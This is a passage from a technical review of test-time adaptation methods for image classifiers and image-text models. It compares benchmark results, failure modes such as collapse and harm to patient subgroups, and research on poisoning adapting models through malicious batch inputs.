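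EATA was the best method when settings were chosen using all the test labels, but the worst, below even the unadapted model, when they were taken from another benchmark. Choosing the settings that gave the lowest entropy produced very poor results for the three methods that minimise entropy over a stream, because a model can reach the lowest possible entropy by putting every image in one class with full confidence.

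Across all five datasets, EATA ranked second and Tent sixth when settings were chosen using test labels, but Tent did better than EATA under four of the five rules that choose settings without labels. MEMO rose from fourth place to first or second under all five of these rules. It resets after each image, so damage from bad settings doesn't carry over to the next one.

Settings that work well on a short test stream can also fail on a longer one. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent reached 59.6% accuracy with settings chosen on another benchmark, close to the 60.2% it reached with the best possible settings. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the stream ten times, settings chosen the same way gave 28.7%, while the best possible settings gave 60.4%.

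Some prototype methods are more exposed to this problem than others. A vendor can choose T3A's single setting on source data before delivery, but MCP and Choi and colleagues' method each used different weights on different benchmarks. Nobody has yet shown how much of these two methods' advantage would remain if the weights were chosen without labels.

A few labels help a lot in choosing settings. With 100 labelled local images, the chosen settings were mostly within one point of the best. All the candidates are scored on the same images, and the main task is to avoid the settings that ruin the model, which is easy with 100 labels. This is why the choice can be so close to the best even though an accuracy of 30% measured on 100 images has a standard error of about 4.6 points. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation by Synergizing Active Learning and Model Selection* (2024) uses this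 idea in a method where people label a few inputs from the stream and the system keeps whichever candidate from a fixed list of settings has the lowest validation loss.

### Corruptions and natural shifts

Even with the best settings, the gains depended heavily on the kind of shift. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Cygert and colleagues used all the test labels to choose the settings. DomainNet-126 contains images of 126 kinds of object in four styles, and ImageNetV2 contains newly collected photographs.

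| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | +18.0 | +6.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| AdaContrast | +15.3 | +3.4 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| RMT | +13.6 | +4.8 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Tent | +13.4 | +2.8 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| SAR | +13.3 | +5.8 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| MEMO | +7.0 | +4.7 | −0.7 | +4.5 |

Of the seven methods tested on DomainNet-126, only AdaContrast improved on the unadapted model. LAME, which adjusts only the model's output, did slightly worse than no adaptation. Each batch contained only ten images, which makes normalisation statistics unreliable, so some of these methods might do better with larger batches.

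The contrast remained with larger batches, however. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023) used batches of 64 in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*. EATA cut the error rate by 30.0 points on ImageNet-C and 8.1 on ImageNet-R, while TTAC-NQ, a variant of the cluster-matching method TTAC, cut it by 23.0 and 4.6.

A likely reason is that noise, blur and fog change the statistics of a whole image in much the same way for every class, and fresh normalisation statistics can undo part of that, whereas a sketch contains different details from a photograph. AdaContrast, RMT and MEMO also have an unfair advantage on corruptions. They adapt with altered copies of each image, and Cygert and colleagues point out that some of these alterations were also used to build the corruption benchmarks. This overlap can't fully explain their results, because AdaContrast and MEMO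 were also the only two methods that clearly helped on ImageNetV2.

Independent benchmarks can also produce conflicting findings. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) describes contrastive learning, the approach behind AdaContrast, as ineffective on ImageNet-C, but Cygert and colleagues measured a 15-point gain there.

Neither Alfarra and colleagues nor Cygert and colleagues tested shifts between locations. WILDS, a collection of natural shifts, includes tissue slides from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different camera sites, which are closer to what an operator faces. The nearest evidence is the clinical work described earlier, where most existing methods performed worse than the unadapted model on patients from Sites A and B, and T3A performed poorly on tissue images. A large gain on ImageNet-C is therefore weak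 evidence that a method will work at a new hospital.

### Image-text models under common rules

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, retested 15 methods for vision-language models, including several that use prototypes or caches. They gave every method the same starting weights and the same single prompt per class, and kept the settings each method's developers recommend.

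They also applied the methods to versions of CLIP further trained on labelled ImageNet images. CoOp learns better prompts. TeCoA trains the image encoder on images altered to fool it, a demanding form of data augmentation. All the figures below are averages over ten datasets, with a ResNet-50 image encoder. A dash means no calibration figure was given.

| Method | CLIP, accuracy | CLIP, calibration error | CoOp, accuracy | TeCoA, accuracy |
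|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.8% | 5.7% | 56.2% | 36.2% |
| Test-time prompt tuning | 57.8% | 11.3% | 57.1% | 36.0% |
| Test-Time Prototype Shifting | 56.9% | 21.2% | 56.9% | 35.8% |
| TDA | 58.1% | 9.2% | 58.4% | 39.9% |
| Dual Prototype Evolving | 57.6% | – | 51.0% | 18.2% |
| ECALP | 59.4% | 32.2% | 58.5% | 41.2% |

The prototype methods improved on prompt tuning, which dates from 2022, by at most 0.3 points. ECALP gained more, but its calibration error was almost six times that of plain CLIP. Prototype Shifting added one point of accuracy and nearly quadrupled the calibration error. It also made the model slightly worse at telling familiar classes from unfamiliar ones, lowering the AUC from 66.2% to 65.1%.

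Papers on new methods often report gains smaller than these differences. *Unleashing the Potential of All Test Samples* (2025) reports an average lead of 0.80 points over BoostAdapter, and *Space Rotation with Basis Transformation for Training-free Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports a lead of 0.5 points over TDA on ImageNet. In the tests by Sheng and colleagues, better prompts alone raised plain CLIP's accuracy on textures by 0.94 points, more than either lead.

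### Does a better starting model leave less to gain?

How much of the reported robustness holds up depends on the method. Prototype Shifting gained 1.0 points on plain CLIP and 0.7 on CoOp but lost 0.4 on TeCoA. TDA gained about the same on CoOp as on plain CLIP and more on TeCoA, although TeCoA's low starting accuracy on these datasets left more room for improvement.

A method can transfer badly to another starting model. For example, Dual Prototype Evolving's accuracy on pet breeds fell from 76.0% to 2.8% on TeCoA. Sheng and colleagues do not explain the drop. They kept the settings meant for ordinary CLIP, as an operator with no labels for tuning might.

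SigLIP, which is trained with a different loss, was much more accurate than CLIP before adaptation. Prototype Shifting slightly lowered SigLIP's average accuracy on the ten datasets, from 73.9% to 73.7%, but raised it on four ImageNet variants from 67.3% to 72.2%. That gain of 4.8 points was larger than the 3.1-point gain for CLIP with a ResNet-50.

Results on corruption benchmarks are also mixed. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent raised the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 used by Choi and colleagues from 39.6% to 60.5%. Cygert and colleagues started with a network from RobustBench, a collection of models built for robustness, and Tent raised its accuracy from 53.6% to 60.2%. The two models reached nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that robust training and adaptation fix some of the same errors. The comparison is rough, however, because the networks and other conditions also differed.

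On ImageNet-C, Alfarra and colleagues report results for a vision transformer with 70.1% error before adaptation, compared with 82.0% for ResNet-50. Tent's gain fell from 24.7 points on ResNet-50 to 15.1 on the transformer, but SAR's stayed at about 26. Adaptation can still help a stronger model, but the gain has to be measured again for each model.

### Tests under a time limit

In most experiments, the next batch arrives only after the method has finished with the last one, but with a camera or a busy server, new inputs keep arriving. Alfarra and colleagues therefore simulated a stream that arrives as fast as the unadapted model can process it. A method that takes k times as long can adapt to only one batch in k, and the latest version of the model classifies the others without further adaptation.

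Tent adapted to one batch in 3, TTAC-NQ to one in 12 and MEMO to one in 54. These are the error rates on ImageNet-C with ResNet-50:

| Method | No time limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Adjusted normalisation statistics only | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| MEMO | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| TTAC-NQ | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% |
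| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% |

Without a time limit, TTAC-NQ was 7.7 points better than only adjusting the normalisation statistics, but its lead shrank to 0.2 points with the limit. On ImageNet-3DCC, which uses depth estimates to make corruptions more realistic, its error rose from 65.7% to 73.6% with the limit, close to the unadapted model's 73.9%. SHOT improved slightly when it made fewer updates.

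The ranking changed with the speed of the stream. SHOT was the worst of five methods when the stream ran at an eighth of full speed or slower, and the second best at half speed or faster. EATA ranked first throughout because it can discard an unhelpful input before computing gradients, which saves time.

Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, apply a stricter rule: a batch that the model has no time for gets no answer and counts as wrong. Accuracy over the whole stream is then

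α · a,

where α is the share of batches answered and a is the accuracy on those batches. ETA, which is EATA without its protection for important weights, answered 41% of the batches at full speed and was right on 45.6% of the images in them. Its overall score was 18.7%, barely above the unadapted model's 18.2%. Refreshing the normalisation statistics took almost no extra time and scored 30.8%.

NEO, which shifts all embeddings by their average, was the closest thing to a prototype method in these tests. It added about a tenth of a millisecond per batch and scored 22.1% with or without the deadline. On a vision transformer, it won 81 of 225 timed comparisons but none without a deadline. When batches arrived at a quarter of full speed, the methods ranked almost the same as they did with no deadline.

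T3A should also keep up with a fast stream, but it improves accuracy only slightly on severe corruptions. For the CLIP methods, speeds that Huang and colleagues measured on ImageNet suggest that if images arrived as fast as plain CLIP can classify them, PTA could process roughly 92% of them, TDA half and Dual Prototype Evolving 4%. Under the stricter rule, TDA's score could then not exceed about 50%, however accurate it was.

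Such deadlines matter much less in intensive care. AdaTTT takes about 1.5 seconds per prediction, so a single machine like the one Lu and Nemati used could update predictions for about 2,400 patients every hour.

### Small devices

A phone may lack the power to adapt continuously and may have few images to adapt to. *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) therefore let each method adapt once to a limited set of images, froze the model, and tested it on a larger set from the same domain. It compared T3A, SHOT, Tent, SAR and NOTE, which adapts the normalisation layers.

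T3A did not improve on the unadapted model on CIFAR-10-C images with severe noise or fog, or when the model was a vision transformer. SHOT, which retrains the encoder, did best in most tests. On noisy images, it raised accuracy from 26.9% to 37.1% after adapting to 128 images, and to about 74% after 8,192. No method worked well with 64 images or fewer.

SHOT's accuracy was 45.3% on the 128 images it had adapted to, eight points higher than on the full set. Testing a method on the same images it adapts to, as is usual, can therefore overstate its accuracy when there are few images.

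SHOT also generalised to classes missing from the adaptation data, reaching 57.4% accuracy on all ten classes after adapting to images from only two. More data did not always help, as SHOT's accuracy with the vision transformer fell from 80% to 72% when the number of images doubled from 4,096 to 8,192.

On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, adapting to 512 images with SHOT raised peak memory by only 8%, so memory was not a major obstacle. Speed is harder to predict from results on large machines. Sreeram and colleagues found that different methods performed best on a Raspberry Pi than on a graphics card, partly because gradient steps run less efficiently on ordinary processors.

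Freezing a model after a short period of adaptation can severely reduce its accuracy. In one test, Sreeram and colleagues allowed one second of extra computing time per corruption, enough for about 20 batches with most gradient-based methods, and then stopped all updates. Five of the six gradient-based methods had 0.10% accuracy on the remaining images, no better than guessing. Their running normalisation statistics had not settled when the model was frozen. SHOT-IM, a simpler version of SHOT that keeps the source statistics, still had 32.2% accuracy.

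### What a convincing test contains

A reader can judge a new prototype method by whether its developers report:

- an unadapted model with the same weights, prompts and inputs, plus a version that only refreshes the normalisation statistics if the method does that too;
- the full method with only the prototype term removed, since that term often contributes less than two points;
- settings fixed before anyone looks at local labels, with the rule for choosing them stated and the same tuning effort for every rival;
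- uncertainty over inputs, found by resampling patients or images and not just by repeating runs on the same ones;
- natural shifts between several places, with a separate result for each place;
- long streams in a realistic order and at a realistic speed, with accuracy reported at the end as well as on average.

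## When does adaptation make a model worse?

No method that uses only inputs can be right at every hospital. Suppose two hospitals have the same distribution of patient measurements but different labels for them, as in the earlier example of concept shift. A method that uses only the measurements changes the model in the same way at both, so a change that corrects errors at one can create errors at the other. Leaving the model unchanged doesn't avoid the problem, because it still makes the same predictions at both hospitals.

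Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, give a numerical case. Two sites receive the same mix of inputs, and the table shows the expected loss, where lower is better:

| | Leave the model alone | Adapt it |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | 0.5625 | 0.2500 |
| Site B | 0.2100 | 0.5275 |

Choosing correctly whether to adapt at each site would give an average loss of 0.23. Never adapting gives 0.386 and always adapting gives 0.389. Any other rule based on the inputs gives an average loss between these two, and more unlabelled data would not help. If the sites are equally likely, such a rule makes the wrong choice at least half the time.

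Real hospitals rarely have identical inputs, so Jhawar and Wang also consider sites whose inputs are similar. The rule then chooses wrongly with a probability of at least (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of what the rule observes at the two sites. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If TV is 0.2, the rule errs at least 40% of the time.

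Before test-time adaptation existed, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved similar limits for every algorithm that has no local labels. They also examined a common remedy, giving more weight to source examples that resemble the local inputs. For some pairs of tasks that the algorithm cannot tell apart, this remedy greatly improves results on one task and badly worsens them on the other.

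### What adaptation has to assume

Adaptation helps in many tests, so those tests must meet conditions that the two hospitals do not meet. One condition is that the relation between input and label stays the same. Most papers leave this assumption implicit, but Gong, Ragab and colleagues (2025) state it explicitly for their prototype method in *Augmented Contrastive Clustering with Uncertainty-Aware Prototyping for Time Series Test Time Adaptation*.

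This condition is not enough by itself, because source data may contain no information about inputs that never occurred there, even if the relation is the same everywhere. Ben David and colleagues showed that the source and local inputs must also be similar, and that some single classifier must work well on both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that when the inputs differ too much, an adapted classifier can have, with a probability above 50%, an error above 50%, even if the relation is the same and a single classifier works well on both.

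Prototype methods also assume that local embeddings still form clusters by class, and that the nearest prototype usually belongs to the right class. The first assumption fails when a shift mixes the classes, as heavy blur can. The second can fail even when the clusters stay distinct, in which case a plot of the embeddings would still look ideal. If a cluster moves more than halfway toward another class's prototype, most of its members get the wrong label, often with low entropy, like the input at 50° in the earlier example.

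Even a correct kind of adaptation can do harm when the shift is small. Jhawar and Wang analyse two equally common classes, centred at −μ and μ on a line with a spread of σ. A shift moves both classes by δ, and recentring subtracts the average of n local inputs. This removes the shift but adds the random error of the average, so it helps only if the size of δ exceeds about

√((μ² + σ²)/n).

With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the threshold is 0.5 for a batch of 20 and 0.1 for a batch of 500. Below the threshold, the unadapted model is better.

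### How wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves

A wrong pseudo-label moves the model in the wrong direction, and the model then assigns more wrong pseudo-labels. In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) study this loop in a classifier that keeps a running estimate of the mean of each of its two classes.

Suppose a fraction ε of the inputs labelled A belong to B. If these errors are random, the average of the inputs labelled A lies a fraction ε of the way from A's true mean to B's. If ε stayed constant, the estimate of A's mean would settle there. But the decision boundary moves with the estimate, so more of B gets the label A, ε rises, and the estimate moves further.

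Hoang and colleagues simulated a classifier adapting to 6,000 inputs from two classes, with true means of 0 and 2 and a spread of 1 in each. The classifier's estimates stayed accurate when its predictions were left alone. When the researchers switched 10% of the correct predictions for the second class to the first, the two estimated clusters merged into one with a mean of 1, and the classifier put everything in the first class. T3A avoids this loop, in which wrong labels distort the estimates and lead to more wrong labels, because the original classifier always assigns its pseudo-labels. Methods that change the encoder are exposed to the loop, and an attacker can start it on purpose.

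Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Prototype Learning for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, put part of the blame on cross-entropy, the usual loss for training on pseudo-labels. It has a separate term for each input, and each term adjusts all the class prototypes to fit that input's label. Their method, DPL, has one term for each class k in the batch:

L_k = −log [ Σ exp(cos(w_k, z_i)/τ), over inputs labelled k ÷ Σ exp(cos(w_k, z_i)/τ), over all inputs ].

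Here w_k is the prototype, which starts as the classifier's weight vector, and z_i is an embedding. The loss is low when the inputs labelled k are, as a group, closer to the prototype than the other inputs are.

Under the formula, each input labelled k receives a pull proportional to its share of the upper sum. Suppose ten correctly labelled inputs have a similarity of 0.8 to the prototype, a mislabelled one has 0.5, and τ is 0.1. The mislabelled input gets only 0.5% of the total pull. Cross-entropy instead pulls hardest on the inputs that fit their labels worst. But if the mislabelled input also has a similarity of 0.8, DPL pulls it just as hard as the others, so confident errors remain a problem.

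DPL also stores an embedding for each class, in case a batch contains no images of that class. It uses images with uncertain predictions by copying their style onto images with confident ones. The results below are for the full method with a ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues chose DPL's settings using source data, as an operator would have to. TSD is an earlier prototype method that also changes the encoder.

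| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.4% | 76.0% | 67.7% | 47.5% |
| Pseudo-labels with cross-entropy | 82.9% | 74.5% | 62.4% | 42.6% |
| TSD | 89.4% | 74.5% | 68.7% | 37.7% |
| DPL | 89.9% | 81.8% | 69.3% | 52.1% |

TSD nearly matched DPL on PACS but lost almost ten points on TerraIncognita, where the unadapted model was wrong more than half the time. Ten of the 14 existing methods in the comparison did worse than no adaptation on TerraIncognita, and nine did worse on VLCS. DPL's advantage was much smaller on corrupted images. Its error on ImageNet-C was 64.7%, compared with 65.3% for Tent.

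Another remedy is to use a few true labels. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) argues that methods without labels can still reinforce their own errors even if they filter inputs or add prototype constraints, so it occasionally requests labels within a fixed budget.

### Unequal classes

Loss terms that push each batch's average prediction toward an even split between classes cause errors when the classes are uneven. If 5% of patients will need a ventilator, a batch of 20 contains one such patient on average, and 36% of batches contain none. But the loss term is lowest when the model predicts that ten patients in the batch will need one.

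In the loss of Choi and colleagues, this term is −0.25 · H(p̄). If the model is fully confident about every patient, each separate prediction has zero entropy and adds nothing to the loss, whichever class it favours. The batch term is −0.05 when one prediction in 20 is positive and −0.17 when ten are. Gradient steps can therefore lower the loss by turning correct negatives into false alarms. An operator could replace the even split with the expected outcome rate, but that rate differs between hospitals, and a new hospital without labels may not know its own.

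Recentring has the same weakness. Jhawar and Wang prove that it moves the decision threshold the wrong way when only the class frequencies have changed. In their model with μ = 2 and σ = 1, the original threshold is 0 and gives 2.3% error. If positives fall from 50% to 5%, the average input moves to −1.8, although neither class has moved. Recentring puts the threshold there, so about 42% of the negatives become false alarms. The best threshold would be 0.74, on the other side of zero.

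An operator cannot tell whether to recentre just from a shift in the average input. The same shift can occur because both classes have really moved, where recentring helps, or because their frequencies have changed, where it hurts. More detailed statistics could sometimes separate the two cases.

Classes can also be equally common overall but arrive in clusters, as when a car drives through a residential area and then along a motorway. Each batch then contains only a few classes. *BP-TTA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the 15 corruptions in sequence, without resetting the model between them. Tent had 84.4% error on CIFAR-10-C, almost twice the unadapted model's 43.5%.

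The order of the inputs can determine whether adaptation is worthwhile. Jhawar and Wang gave models the same images from CIFAR-100-C and DomainNet-126 in different orders and found that the best of five options, one of which was not to adapt, could change with the order. Statistics that ignore order could not detect this change, but statistics that tracked the inputs in sequence sometimes could.

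BP-TTA balances the classes in each batch using a memory of recent images that the model classified confidently. It keeps only the most confident images of over-represented classes in each new batch and fills the other classes from memory, repeating the most confident image if the memory has too few. It then trains the model to make the same predictions for altered copies of images as for the originals, and adds a loss of 1 − cos(z, p) to pull each confident embedding z toward its class prototype p. The prototypes start as the classifier's weight vectors and are updated to follow the local embeddings.

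These are the error rates with each part alone and with both:

| Version | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 46.5% | 81.9% |
| Prototype pull, ordinary batches | 50.9% | 66.0% | 68.2% |
| Balanced batches, no prototype pull | 25.6% | 37.8% | 67.8% |
| Both | 21.8% | 36.6% | 66.8% |

On the two CIFAR benchmarks, aligning inputs with prototypes made the model worse overall until the batches were balanced. Once they were balanced, it reduced error by 1.0 to 3.8 points.

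These tests do not cover a class that is rare overall. If 5% of patients are positive, a balanced batch of 64 needs 32 positives, but only about three of every 64 new patients would be positive. The rest would come from memory or repeated copies, so one confident false positive could appear in the batch many times. Training on batches that are half positive could also raise the predicted risk for every patient.

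### Inputs from a class the model does not know

A classifier for normal white blood cells may receive a leukaemic cell. The softmax has to divide all the probability among the known classes, so it can give a confident answer for a cell that resembles none of them. With two prototypes and τ = 0.1, an embedding with similarities of 0.3 and 0 gets a 95% probability for the first class. An embedding with similarities of 0.77 and 0.64 gets only 77%, although it is much closer to both prototypes.

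The unfamiliar cell therefore passes an entropy filter. A method that changes the encoder then pulls similar cells toward the known prototype, while a method that updates prototypes adds the cell to the class average. In both cases, the model scores the next leukaemic cell as more similar to normal cells. Requiring a minimum similarity to a prototype can catch some of these inputs, but a distribution shift also lowers the similarity of inputs from known classes.

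Mishra, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery*, tested CLIP on corrupted images after giving it the names of only half the classes. Their method, PACT, tries to group the other images into new classes:

1. Collect a first set of about 1,000 images, and label each with the known class that CLIP considers most likely.
2. Adjust the image encoder's normalisation layers to bring images closer to the text embeddings of those labels. Give more weight to images whose most likely class has a clear lead.
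3. Freeze the encoder, and average the image embeddings for each known class to obtain its prototype.
4. Place additional prototypes where images lie far from all existing ones.
5. Assign each image to the nearest prototype, and let the prototypes slowly follow the images assigned to them. For known classes, the text-based prediction decides which images count.

For comparison, Mishra and colleagues extended existing methods with a step that separates unfamiliar images and groups them. On CIFAR-10-C, the extended Tent correctly classified 60.1% of images from known classes but only 6.8% of those from new ones. UniEnt, which was designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, reached 71.2% and 7.8%. PACT was less accurate than UniEnt on known classes, at 65.4%, but much more accurate on new ones, at 47.2%. The scores were calculated after matching the discovered groups to the true classes in whichever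 way gave the best result.

Mishra and colleagues then removed the encoder adjustment, the image-based prototypes, or both:

| Encoder adjusted | Known prototypes from | CIFAR-100-C, known | CIFAR-100-C, new | DomainNet, known | DomainNet, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Text | 13.8% | 16.4% | 24.5% | 25.9% |
| No | Images | 28.4% | 17.8% | 51.7% | 32.6% |
| Yes | Text | 22.0% | 22.2% | 32.9% | 35.3% |
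| Yes | Images | 33.7% | 24.3% | 53.7% | 39.7% |

Image-based prototypes mainly helped with known classes. New classes have no names, so their prototypes must come from images. If known classes keep text prototypes, the modality gap makes the comparison between known and new classes unfair. Adjusting the encoder raised accuracy on new classes by 5.8 to 9.3 points, even though step 2 labels every new-class image as a known class.

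PACT reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. On CIFAR-100-C, it misplaced about three quarters of the images from new classes. In the main tests, every method was given the number of new classes. When the methods had to estimate this number, PACT's lead on ImageNet-C fell from 5.3 points to 1.6.

### Collapse on long streams

Over a long stream, self-reinforcing errors can lead to collapse, in which a model predicts fewer and fewer classes. Hoang and colleagues found that a collapsed model on CIFAR-10-C labelled almost every animal "deer" and the vehicles "airplane". Classes with the most similar embeddings in the source model were the most likely to merge.

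Short tests can miss the harm from adaptation. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually gives way to another. They set each stream's difficulty so that an unadapted ResNet-50 stayed at about 34%, 17% or 2% accuracy. Their deliberately simple method, also called RDumb, trains with ETA, which minimises entropy on selected inputs, and restores the original weights every 1,000 batches.

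| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Fresh normalisation statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA, no resets | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Of the seven published methods that take gradient steps, only EATA stayed more accurate than the unadapted model at all three levels. With a vision transformer on the medium streams, however, EATA's accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb. Recomputing the normalisation statistics for each batch did not cause collapse, because nothing carries over from one batch to the next.

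Resets work well here because ETA improves quickly and declines slowly. It reached its best accuracy after about 200 batches, so a reset loses little accuracy compared with the decline it reverses. In a separate test, accuracy was 42.1% when resetting every 125 batches, 46.7% every 1,000, and 46.4% every 2,000. The best interval will differ for a model that declines faster.

Another option is to reset the model only when there is a warning sign. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets it when the entropy or the distribution of its predictions drifts, and reports accuracy 2 to 3 points higher than RDumb on the medium streams.

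Hoang and colleagues designed PeTTA to prevent collapse without full resets. It keeps a running average of the embeddings that the model assigns to each class, and compares it with that class's stored source average. The difference, scaled by the spread of the source embeddings, gives a drift score between 0 and 1. As the score rises, PeTTA updates the model more slowly and penalises distance from the source weights more strongly. Another loss keeps the model's predictions close to those of the source model.

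To test it, they ran models through the same 15 corruptions 20 times, with classes arriving in clusters. RoTTA and TRIBE, two earlier methods designed for clustered or unbalanced streams, are included in these error rates:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, first pass | CIFAR-10-C, last pass | ImageNet-C, first pass | ImageNet-C, last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
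| RoTTA | 24.6% | 70.3% | 68.3% | 99.6% |
| TRIBE | 15.3% | 18.0% | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| RDumb | 31.1% | 32.4% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| PeTTA | 24.3% | 23.0% | 65.3% | 60.2% |

RoTTA and TRIBE looked safe in the first pass through the test data but deteriorated in later passes. PeTTA remained stable and beat RDumb, but the comparison may be unfair to RDumb. Hoang and colleagues describe RDumb as resetting the model after every 1,000 images, whereas Press and colleagues reset it after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. A reset after 1,000 images would come long before ETA, the adaptation method RDumb uses, reaches its best accuracy.

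Sójka and colleagues later found the opposite ranking when they ran RDumb and PeTTA on five long streams with batches of 64. RDumb averaged 53.3% accuracy, the highest of all the methods they tried, compared with 46.6% for PeTTA and 36.4% without adaptation. With batches of ten, RDumb and PeTTA were nearly level, at 46.2% and 46.3%.

The largest conflict in results is over PeTTA's accuracy on the gradually changing corruptions of Press and colleagues. Sójka and colleagues measured 13.4%, below the unadapted model's 16.8%, while Hoang and colleagues had reported about 36%. Different settings could explain the gap. An operator can't assume that PeTTA will be stable on one stream because it was stable on another, and periodic resets remain a hard baseline to beat.

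### Why fixed source prototypes do not stop drift

Keeping the source prototypes fixed does not determine which inputs end up near them. A loss that pulls every embedding to its nearest prototype is lowest when each embedding lies exactly on a prototype, even if the encoder places all the cats on the dog prototype. A frozen encoder keeps the cat embeddings where they are, but if adaptation changes the encoder, each small step can move a few more of them across the boundary, and the loss then holds them there.

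The prototypes slow this process because they penalise embeddings that move away from all the classes, which may partly explain why the losses of Chung and colleagues stabilised Tent. Other fixed references also delay drift without always preventing it. TRIBE uses the unchanged source model as one of its references, yet it collapsed on ImageNet-C in Hoang and colleagues' test. In the same test, the error of RMT, which also uses the source model's embeddings, fell from 72.3% to 68.3% over the first eight passes, then rose to 74.7% by the twentieth.

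PeTTA also uses source averages as a warning signal, but it can miss a class that the model has stopped predicting. Each batch's drift score covers only the classes that the model predicts in that batch, so once the model stops predicting cats, the cat average no longer affects the score. If the cats now lie on the dog prototype, the dog average has not moved, and the score stays low.

The method's results depended on combining several safeguards. On ImageNet-C, average error over the 20 passes was 93.4% without safeguards and 92.9% with a fixed penalty for moving away from the source weights. Keeping predictions close to the source model brought it down to 68.1%, and the full method lowered it further to 60.5%.

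A tighter anchor also limits useful adaptation. When Sójka and colleagues gave four published methods a frozen teacher, the number of collapses in 40 long tests fell from 21 to three. But on the repeated ImageNet-C corruptions, freezing CoTTA's teacher lowered its accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. The original CoTTA had adapted well over those 20 passes, although the number of images it misclassified but the source model had classified correctly was still rising.

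### Small groups of patients

Adaptation can also raise average accuracy while making a model worse for a minority. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients come from a ward with a new sensor that shifts every measurement by 1, and the other 10% come from a ward with the old one. The local average moves by 0.9. Recentring leaves a shift of only 0.1 for the majority but creates a shift of −0.9 for the minority. With equally common classes, μ = 2 and σ = 1, the error rates are:

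| Patients | Before recentring | After recentring |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Minority | 2.3% | 6.9% |
| All | 7.4% | 2.8% |

Overall error falls by more than half, while the minority's error triples. These figures were calculated from a simple model, not measured on patients, but methods that apply one correction to everyone work by the same mechanism.

Aligning inputs with prototypes can also make a model worse for a small group within a class. If a class contains two groups in proportions of 90 to 10, its average embedding lies nine times as far from the smaller group as from the larger one. A squared-distance loss then pulls each member of the smaller group nine times as hard, toward a point that mostly represents the larger group. This does harm if the difference between the groups matters for the diagnosis. For example, some people with chronic lung disease live with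 carbon dioxide levels that would be alarming in other patients. If the encoder removes this difference, the model may misestimate how close they are to needing a ventilator.

The risk is plausible, since Latte did worse at two of four camera locations and Lu and Nemati themselves warn about small groups. Hoang and colleagues observed similar classes merging, which suggests that groups whose embeddings already lie close to another class would be affected first.

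## Can someone harm a model through the inputs it adapts to?

If an attacker sends a misleading input to an ordinary model, only the answer to that input is wrong. The model stays the same, so other users' results don't change. An adapting model lacks this separation, and one user's input can affect another user's result in three ways:

- Shared batch statistics: fresh normalisation statistics come from every input in a batch, so one image immediately changes how the network processes the others.
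- Shared weights: a gradient step on a malicious input changes the model that classifies later inputs.
- Shared prototypes: a malicious input that enters a class average or a cache shifts the reference point for later inputs.

A shared online service that accepts inputs from strangers is the most exposed. If a hospital runs its own copy of a model, an attacker would first need to get data into the hospital's systems.

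### An attacker who sees the whole batch

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested a powerful attacker, such as a malicious insider, who knows the model's current weights and can read but not change the other images in the batch. The attacker doesn't need to know the training data or the adaptation method. In each trial, the researchers picked one image at random from a batch of 200 and chose a wrong label for it. The attack succeeded if the adapted model gave that label to the unaltered image.

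The table shows the range of success rates over six adaptation methods:

| Benchmark | Malicious images in the batch | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5% | 23–26% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 83–93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 5% | 26–47% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 2.5% | 58–81% |
| ImageNet-C | 5% | 93–99% |

Batch statistics were the main weakness. A method that updated only these statistics was at least as vulnerable as the five methods that also updated weights. Restoring the weights after every batch would not stop this attack, because the harm occurs within the batch.

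The malicious images in these trials could look like anything. When they had to look almost the same as ordinary images, the attacker needed 32 of the 200 images to approach 100% success on ImageNet-C. Wu and colleagues also tested an attack on all the other images at once. When 10% of the images were malicious, Tent's error on the rest of the batch rose from 45.5% to 75.0%.

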